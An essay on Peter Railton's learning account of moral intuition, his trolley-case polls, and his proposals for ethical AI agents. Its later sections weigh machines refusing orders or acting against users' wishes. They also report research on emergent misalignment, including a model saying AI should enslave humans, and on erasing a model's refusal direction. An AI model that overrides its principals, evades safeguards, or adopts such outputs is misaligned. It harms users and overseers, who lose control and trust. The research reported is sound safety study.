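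The findings about older children fit his view better. Across a range of cultures, three- and four-year-olds treat moral wrongs as more serious than breaches of social rules. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, stressed that children of this age resist an authority's rule if they think it unduly harmful or unfair, and give the harm or unfairness as their reason. Probably few parents teach their children to do this. From about the age of six, some children in meat-eating families refuse to eat meat, and they mention animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do.

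Someone who believes in an inborn moral sense can accept all of this. Railton replied that an inborn rule against harm would be useless to a child who could not yet recognise harm. She would have to learn which acts hurt people and which are accidents, and by then she would already be doing much of what the rule was supposed to explain. This is a strong argument that moral judgment requires learning, but not that learning is enough. Railton himself said that the answer to "nature or nurture" is always both.

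Brain imaging gives him some further support. Several reviews of imaging studies have found that moral judgment relies heavily on the default network, a set of connected brain regions that people also use to remember events, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking. This fits Railton's view that moral judgment grows out of general abilities, since a special moral faculty might have had its own region. He added that it was "much too early" for a definitive picture. The overlap is also weak evidence of how people acquire their judgments. Cushman, Kumar and Railton (2017) wrote, in the introduction to a collection on moral learning, that research on the mechanisms of moral judgment had overshadowed the question of how people learn them.

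### The trolley cases

Railton applied his account to the most studied puzzle about moral intuition. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In Switch, you can send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one worker. In Footbridge, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Over several years, Railton polled the undergraduates in his ethics lectures, who answered anonymously on handheld devices. About 80% said that one should switch the trolley, and about 75% said that one should not push the man, although either act would kill one person and save five. Other researchers have found the same split in many countries.

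One explanation is that pushing the man uses him as a means, whereas the worker's death in Switch is a side effect. The Loop case is a problem for this explanation. In Loop, the sidetrack curves back to the main line, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large worker standing on the loop. His body is the means of saving the five, but about 80% of the students would still turn the trolley toward him.

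Greene had proposed that the thought of using one's own muscles to kill someone sets off an emotional alarm. Fiery Cushman later gave this idea a basis in learning theory. People can learn by modeling what leads to what, or by attaching a good or bad value to an act based on how it turned out before. Railton illustrated the second kind of learning with a man who flips the light switch on his cellar stairs on his way to replace the dead bulb. Cushman suggested that shoving people has acquired a bad value in much the same way, and that the value persists even when a shove would save five lives.

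Railton invented three cases to test these explanations:

- **Beckon.** A large man stands across the track, unable to see the trolley. If you beckon to him, he will step in front of it and die, and the five will live.
- **Wave.** You can wave the five workers off the track. Another worker will see you too, step onto the track and die.
- **Bus.** A suicide bomber is running towards the closing doors of a crowded bus as you and a large man get off. If you push the man into the bomber, both of them will die on the pavement. Otherwise the bomb will kill five passengers.

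The table gives the typical results from the 2020 chapter, then those from the classes Railton had polled most recently when he wrote the 2017 paper. The last column shows how many students would trust a roommate or friend less after learning that he or she had acted.

| Case | Should act (typical) | Should act (2017 paper) | Would trust the person less (2017 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | about 80% | 85% | 18% |
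| Loop | about 80% | 90% | not given |
| Wave | 70–90% | 87% | 13% |
| Footbridge | 25–30% | 41% | 78% |
| Beckon | 30–40% | 42% | 79% |
| Bus | not given | 70% | 20% |

Muscular force does not explain these answers, because most students reject beckoning, which takes no force, while most accept a violent shove in Bus. A learned aversion to a particular gesture cannot explain them either, because beckoning and waving are nearly the same movement.

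Railton's own explanation is that students imagine performing the act and ask what kind of person would do it. Their answers about trust fit this explanation. No student in the 2017 results would trust a friend more for pushing the man in Footbridge, although 41% said one should push him, so the distrust is not just disapproval of a wrong act. Bus was the only case in which the most common answer was that they would trust the person more (41%). Railton also asked how students would expect to feel if they later approached the victim's family. For Switch, Loop and Wave, they mostly predicted regret and guilt, with some hope that the family would understand. For Footbridge and Beckon, they predicted regret and shame, with little hope of being understood. Railton took the shame to mean that they thought others would see the act as a sign of bad character.

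Railton added a case without anyone whose character could be judged. Students considered whether to program self-driving cars to avoid five pedestrians by hitting a wall and killing the passenger. Support rose from 35% to 65% over several years, whereas the split in the trolley cases persisted. A simpler explanation for this change is that the students' early reluctance may have been partly self-interest. In one class, 66% of the students had at first imagined themselves inside the car, and support rose from 38% to 57% after they saw this result.

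Railton called the polls "suggestive only". The classes in the 2017 paper had about 30 to 55 students, who saw each other's answers and may have tried to be consistent. Their intuitions also changed more than his emphasis on persistence suggests. By the end of one term, 56% said they would push the man in Footbridge. The old distinction between means and side effects still fits every case in the table except Loop and Bus, and Railton noted that the order of the cases may affect people's answers to Loop.

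He therefore also relied on other people's experiments. Several found that, on average, people who would push the man score higher on psychopathy scales and lower on measures of empathy or altruism. Another found that people's impressions of an agent's character influence their judgments in such dilemmas. But Railton also cited a 2018 study by Conway and colleagues, which found that willingness to sacrifice one person does partly reflect concern for the greater good. On balance, the students' distrust seems to have some basis, though an average difference between groups is weak evidence about any particular friend.

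The students may be wrong about the act even if they are right about character. Railton had drawn this distinction in 1984, when he argued that Juan could have the character he ought to have and still act wrongly by visiting his wife. He kept to it here, allowing that the undesirable character of people who would willingly push might not be a decisive reason to let five people die.

### Whether learned intuitions can be trusted

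Greene objected that in unusual cases, intuitions may give "the right answers to the wrong questions". He accepted most of Railton's psychology and had largely given up his earlier view that the aversion to pushing was inborn. But he held that learning produces good intuitions only if the learner has representative examples and feedback that matches the values that matter. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do badly at ice fishing in Manitoba. Similarly, nearly every violent shove that people have seen or heard of did more harm than good, so their experience has not prepared them for one that saves five lives.

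Bad feedback is a greater danger in public controversies, where each side may train its members to feel more strongly what they already feel. Greene also pointed out that a system that learns flexibly can still be rigid when someone has to decide. He used Railton's favourite comparison against him, noting that if the grammar of English changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong.

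*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, raises a related objection. It accepts that moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning, but argues that philosophers must still give reasons to trust them before using them in arguments. This seems right, because we trust a chess master's hunches on the strength of her wins, and moral judgment has no comparable measure of success. Railton's best candidate for one is the suffering and benefit that people can observe in others and feel through empathy. That could teach a child that cruelty is wrong, but it helps much less with the footbridge case, where people suffer whatever one does.

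Railton had already conceded much of this. In a passage from his 2014 paper that Greene quotes, he wrote that statistical learning and empathy "are not magic" and that biased experience will produce biased responses. In 2017 he explained that everyone grows up in a particular family and social position, and so learns from a skewed sample of human life. Implicit bias seems to be fully established only around age six, and it tends to favour groups of higher standing. Members of a stigmatised group often share the negative stereotypes about themselves. An inborn preference for one's own group would not have this effect, so the finding supports Railton's view that children learn their social attitudes, though it also shows that they readily learn bad ones.

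His remedy was wider experience. According to the research he reviewed, prejudice falls most reliably when people from different groups work together towards a common goal and take each other's perspective. He also noted that attitudes towards gay people changed rapidly once others realised they already had gay colleagues and relatives. He thought people should also compare and discuss their intuitions, since each person's experience is limited in different ways.

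These are sensible ways to improve intuitions, but experience can also make people more prejudiced, and the new attitude may feel just as compelling as the old one. Judging whether a change was an improvement requires evidence about whom each attitude harms and whether the beliefs behind it are true. There is plenty of such evidence about attitudes toward gay people, and it is a better reason to reject the old attitude than the fact that most people's intuitions have changed.

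## Ethics for artificial agents: Railton's proposal and its critics

If people learn to judge right and wrong with the same general abilities they use to learn about everything else, a machine with similar abilities might learn to do so too. Railton discussed this idea in an October 2016 talk at New York University called "Machine Morality: Building or Learning?". He spoke about it again in Montreal and at a 2019 conference in Puerto Rico run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. He developed the New York talk into the 2020 chapter that also contains his trolley polls. In May 2022 he gave three Uehiro Lectures on AI. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2022 Lectures* page, details of a book will follow.

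Railton came to the subject as an outsider. At his second Oxford lecture, he warned the audience that they were entering "an expertise free zone" (Railton 2022).

### The competence Railton wants machines to have

In his first lecture, Railton (2022) listed several dangers of AI, including a superintelligence that nobody can control, but he concentrated on what he called "not so super" machine intelligence. People already let partly intelligent systems drive cars, look after the elderly and sort job applications, work they would not give to a person who failed to notice when someone was getting hurt.

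Railton wanted such systems to be responsive to ethically relevant features, which means reliably detecting what matters morally in a situation and responding appropriately. These features include harm, risk, consent, fairness and deception, which nearly every moral theory treats as important. He did not ask for full moral agency, which might require self-consciousness and moral emotions. He made a similar distinction about language, where a program can hold a useful conversation, ask for missing information and correct its mistakes without understanding language as people do. In the 2020 chapter, Railton suggested that a machine might translate "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" without feeling nostalgia. It might likewise work out what someone wants, and give weight to it, without sharing that person's feelings.

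Railton argued that writing rules would do little to produce this competence. He said no household robot could obey the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Letting you drive to work risks a crash, and locking you in to prevent one is itself a harm. Better rules would not help much, because the robot would still have to recognise the situations they apply to. Railton compared this to having an excellent grammar of Finnish, which would not enable him to speak the language. He had similar doubts about a vast database of popular verdicts, which he compared to an internet recommendation system. Most of the problem is identifying which features of a situation to look up, and a machine would still have to do that.

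He thinks the recent history of AI favours learning instead. For decades, programmers tried to put human chess expertise into machines. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, started with little more than the rules, played against itself and became far stronger. Learning also worked in machine vision. Without being programmed to do so, networks trained on huge numbers of images came to detect edges, then combinations of edges, then more complex shapes, much as the human visual system does. But a chess program can learn from the clear result of each game, and nobody can score moral judgments so simply. Railton therefore needs some other account of what would lead a machine to learn ethics.

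### Why learning requires trust

Railton gave that account in the chapter, mostly by describing infants. His argument has five steps.

1. An agent needs a model of whatever it is trying to influence. Railton cited a result from control theory, the "good regulator theorem", which holds that the ideal regulator of a system must use a model of that system. Infants therefore have to model the people they depend on, and a machine that works among people has to do the same.
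2. Building such a model requires trust that comes before any evidence for it. An infant who waited for proof that her senses were reliable would never learn anything, because she would need her senses to get the proof. She also has to rely on the people around her before she knows whether they deserve it. Railton called this "default trust". Experience then teaches her whom to trust and how far.
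3. Cooperation has to start in the same way, with someone making the first move. Game theorists have found that a disposition to cooperate first and return cooperation can spread through a population and hold out against opportunists. Language depends on it, since nobody would bother to listen if speakers were rarely sincere.
4. The abilities that make someone a good partner also serve ethical judgment. They include seeing what others need, telling an accident from ill will, and giving weight to other people's aims.
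5. Ethical responsiveness may therefore be part of general intelligence. If engineers add ethics to a finished machine, someone else can take it out again. If the machine's ethics developed together with its other abilities, removing it would damage them.

The fifth step would be very useful for safety if true, but Railton's evidence for it is thin. He pointed out that psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention and impulse control, and are bad at foreseeing harm even to themselves. But he admitted that "Machiavellian" people can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He answered that such people can exploit a community of inquirers but could not build or sustain one. Self-driving cars that shared their data, for instance, would learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that kept it for strategic advantage.

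This answer shows that a society of selfish machines would probably learn less than a society of cooperative ones, but not that a single capable machine has to be decent. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text that people wrote for one another, most of it more or less sincerely. Much like the Machiavellian, it can benefit from their honesty whether or not it is honest itself.

Railton's argument also depends on the machine starting with some disposition to cooperate. He treated default trust and curiosity as "priors", starting assumptions that experience can revise, and left engineers to work out how to supply them. He tentatively suggested that a machine might watch people for countless hours and try to predict the next second, then the next minute, and that self-driving cars might learn to combine forcefulness and deference in a crowded car park at holiday time. Such training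 would teach a machine about people but not to care about them, and much of its morality would therefore have to come from its starting disposition.

### Whose values, and whose orders

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. In the 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, Railton said he wanted machines to be able to learn the best-justified values and keep correcting them. He even hoped they would correct some of our values, as they may correct our views in medicine. He said alignment could not mean giving machines our value system, because we do not share one. It could not mean averaging current opinion either, because average opinion two or three hundred years ago was very different and people now criticise much of it.

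Railton is a moral realist, but he did not want engineers to wait for the true moral theory. He noted that statisticians disagree about the foundations of their subject, yet nobody thinks they must settle this before anyone builds a robot that learns from evidence. The robot should reach conclusions that most of the well-supported approaches would accept. He recommended the same policy in ethics, with machines built to act in ways that good moral theories agree on.

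The policy is sensible, yet one of Railton's own examples seems to fall outside it. An AI carer notices a worrying change in an elderly patient, who asks it not to tell the doctor. Railton hoped that the carer could consider whether silence was in the patient's interest. A consequentialist would often want it to tell the doctor, while someone who puts more weight on a patient's right to decide would want it to keep quiet. The carer would have to rely on its own judgment in the kind of case where thoughtful people disagree. It would probably be better for the patient to agree beforehand on what the carer will report.

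Railton had a stronger reason for wanting machines that can refuse orders. A perfectly obedient machine will obey a malicious user as readily as anyone else, and he thought the only defence against such users was trustworthy machines as allies. He compared the problem to bringing up a child, since parents want children who can refuse a harmful order, such as a substitute teacher's instruction to jab a classmate with a pencil. In the chapter he proposed that machines should be somewhat uncertain about the goals people give them, so that they can notice evidence of harm, suspend the task and ask for advice.

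The danger is that a machine able to reject bad orders can also reject good ones. Railton said in his second lecture that the promise and threat of such autonomy could not be separated. When his interviewer at the Future of Life Institute asked how he would balance the possible benefits of moral learning against a catastrophe if it went wrong, he replied, "Wish I had an answer." He added that a system, like a person, will learn badly from bad data, and he knew of no guarantee against existential risk from AI.

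Much of his case, though, requires only a machine that can pause or refuse. If it refuses by mistake, someone can usually find another way to do the job. A machine that acts against its user's wishes by mistake may do far more harm, and the argument about malicious users does not justify building one. Railton did not distinguish these two kinds of autonomy, and doing so would make his proposal considerably safer.

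The question has become more pressing as companies turn language models into agents. In *Living with Artificial Agents*, a March 2026 lecture at the University of Delaware, Railton described this as a way to overcome the limits of learning only from text. He warned that it also increases the risk of machines escaping human control, and argued that concern for safety and ethics must be part of what guides them from within.

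### Making agreements with machines

Railton thinks that people will have to negotiate with some of these agents. He argued in the chapter that this is less strange than it sounds, because people already negotiate with corporations and governments. These have goals, make plans and enter into contracts, although they have no single consciousness and outsiders often cannot tell how they reached a decision. People have developed institutions for dealing with them, with mixed success.

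Railton gave his third Oxford lecture a deliberately recursive title about living among artificial agents who live among artificial agents, according to the transcript from the Oxford Uehiro Centre (2022). Discussing this theme afterwards with the philosopher Katrien Devolder, he gave the example of a fleet of automated fishing boats (Devolder, 2022). He said that if each boat values only its own catch, the fleet will overfish, as people do, but if each also gives some value to the others' success, the boats can learn to fish sustainably. He thinks a machine's concern for others need only mean this and need not involve "caring with a warm heart".

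Suppose the example has ten boats, and an extra day at sea adds 10 to a boat's catch but reduces every boat's future catch, including its own, by 2. A boat that counts only its own catch gains 10 − 2 = 8, so it goes out. If it gives weight *w* to the catch of each of the other nine boats, the day is worth 8 − 18*w* to it, and it stays in port only if *w* is greater than 4/9. The boats can learn what overfishing does, but their designers have to give them enough concern for each other's catches to avoid it.

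Railton argued that people would have duties towards such agents as well. A driver could gain a few seconds by tricking a self-driving car with a misleading movement. If many drivers did this, the cars would learn to block them, and everyone would be stuck at the junction again. He also imagined an artificial agent that makes money by trading and lends you some. He thought that if you don't repay the loan, you may have wronged the agent itself, even if it feels nothing.

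Several people at the lectures objected to this, including the philosopher Jeff McMahan. Kiener reported their argument in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*: something is in your interest only if it makes your life go better, and an AI system has no well-being to improve. Railton conceded that artificial interests differ from human ones but insisted they are genuine, because events can advance or hinder a system's objectives. Kiener added that we can rely on a machine but hardly trust it in the full sense. Unlike a friend who fails to turn up on moving day, a broken computer does not betray you. Parties to a contract must also be accountable to each other, and Railton agreed that AI systems are not yet accountable in any morally relevant sense.

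The objection doesn't affect Railton's traffic example, since deceiving the cars makes things worse for other people. The loan example is harder for him to defend. A thermostat has an objective in a thin sense, but nobody wrongs it by opening a window. Railton could say that a trading agent is much more sophisticated, but he would need to explain why sophistication creates an interest that counts morally. Without that explanation, it is more plausible that the defaulting borrower wrongs the agent's owners and other people who depend on honest lending.

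He also hoped that a community of humans and machines could resist a single dominant AI. He told Devolder that the other machines would not want it to take over, because they could not then achieve their own goals. He compared this with a population that watches for would-be dictators, and said of a technical solution, "You can't programme a guarantee". In the chapter he added that even superintelligent machines should see that humans are worth more to them as partners than as "peons or fodder".

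This is the least convincing part of the proposal. Machines might prefer to cooperate with one another at our expense, especially if many were copies of one system with the same goals. Bargains between selfish parties also require each to have something to offer or some power to retaliate. Corporations keep many agreements because courts can punish them and because they cannot operate without people. A machine that could do everything humans do, and that no court could punish, would have neither reason to keep its agreements with us.

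### Two arguments against moral machines

The philosopher Robert Sparrow opposes building ethics into machines. In "Why Machines Cannot Be Moral" (2021), he argued that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, so two people in the same position may rightly answer it differently. He also held that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. For example, advice about grief means more from someone who has grieved. Because a machine has no such life, Sparrow thought it could offer only a shallow imitation of ethics.

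Railton can accept much of this, because he asked for functional competence, and a car can detect that a cyclist has fallen without having a life story. But Sparrow's argument counts against the more ambitious hope that machines will correct our moral views. If they offer corrections, we will have to judge their arguments on the merits, without giving the machines the authority we might give a wise friend.

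In 2025, Matthieu Queloz made a different argument, this one about language models. When the truths in a subject fit together, a model can use the information it has to fill gaps and correct errors. Queloz argued that moral truths often do not fit together, because values such as liberty and equality conflict and no formula settles how to rank them. A model is therefore less able to fill gaps and correct errors this way in ethics than in chemistry.

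Railton agrees that morality is not a deductive system. He accepted the philosopher W. D. Ross's point that duties can conflict and that no strict rule determines which is weightier. He thinks that learning can produce good judgment without such a rule, as it does in experienced people. This is plausible for the teacher with the pencil, where everything relevant supports the same answer, but less so for the AI carer, where a model could learn how people usually decide without learning whether they decide well.

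### Evidence from language models

Language models now provide a partial test of Railton's claim that ethical responsiveness is hard to separate from general ability. The relevant research was about model safety, not his theory, so its connection to his claim is an inference.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the people in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

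The second result is more interesting for Railton because the code was equally flawed in both cases, but writing it betrayed the user in only one. The model seems to have generalised from the kind of agent that would do such a thing, much as Railton's students judged the kind of person who would push a man off a footbridge. This supports his view that a learning system can acquire a broad, connected representation of moral character. It also shows how easily a little bad training can turn that representation in the wrong direction while leaving the model able to write code and hold a conversation.

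Other studies give more direct evidence against the idea that ethics would be hard to remove. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models and found that, in each, refusing harmful requests depended on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Erasing that direction made the models comply with harmful requests, with little loss of their other abilities. In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Some tricks for getting around a model's safeguards suppress the refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

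Railton's standard has two parts, noticing what matters and responding to it, and these results suggest that a model can do the first without the second. A model that could not recognise harm would probably be worse at understanding stories, medical questions and ordinary requests, so this ability may well be hard to remove. The tendency to act on what it notices is apparently much easier to remove. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests after the models have learned most of what they know from text. This is close to the method Railton warned against, in which engineers add ethics to a finished intelligence, and the results support his warning. They do not show whether a machine that had learned to cooperate from the beginning would be any harder to corrupt.
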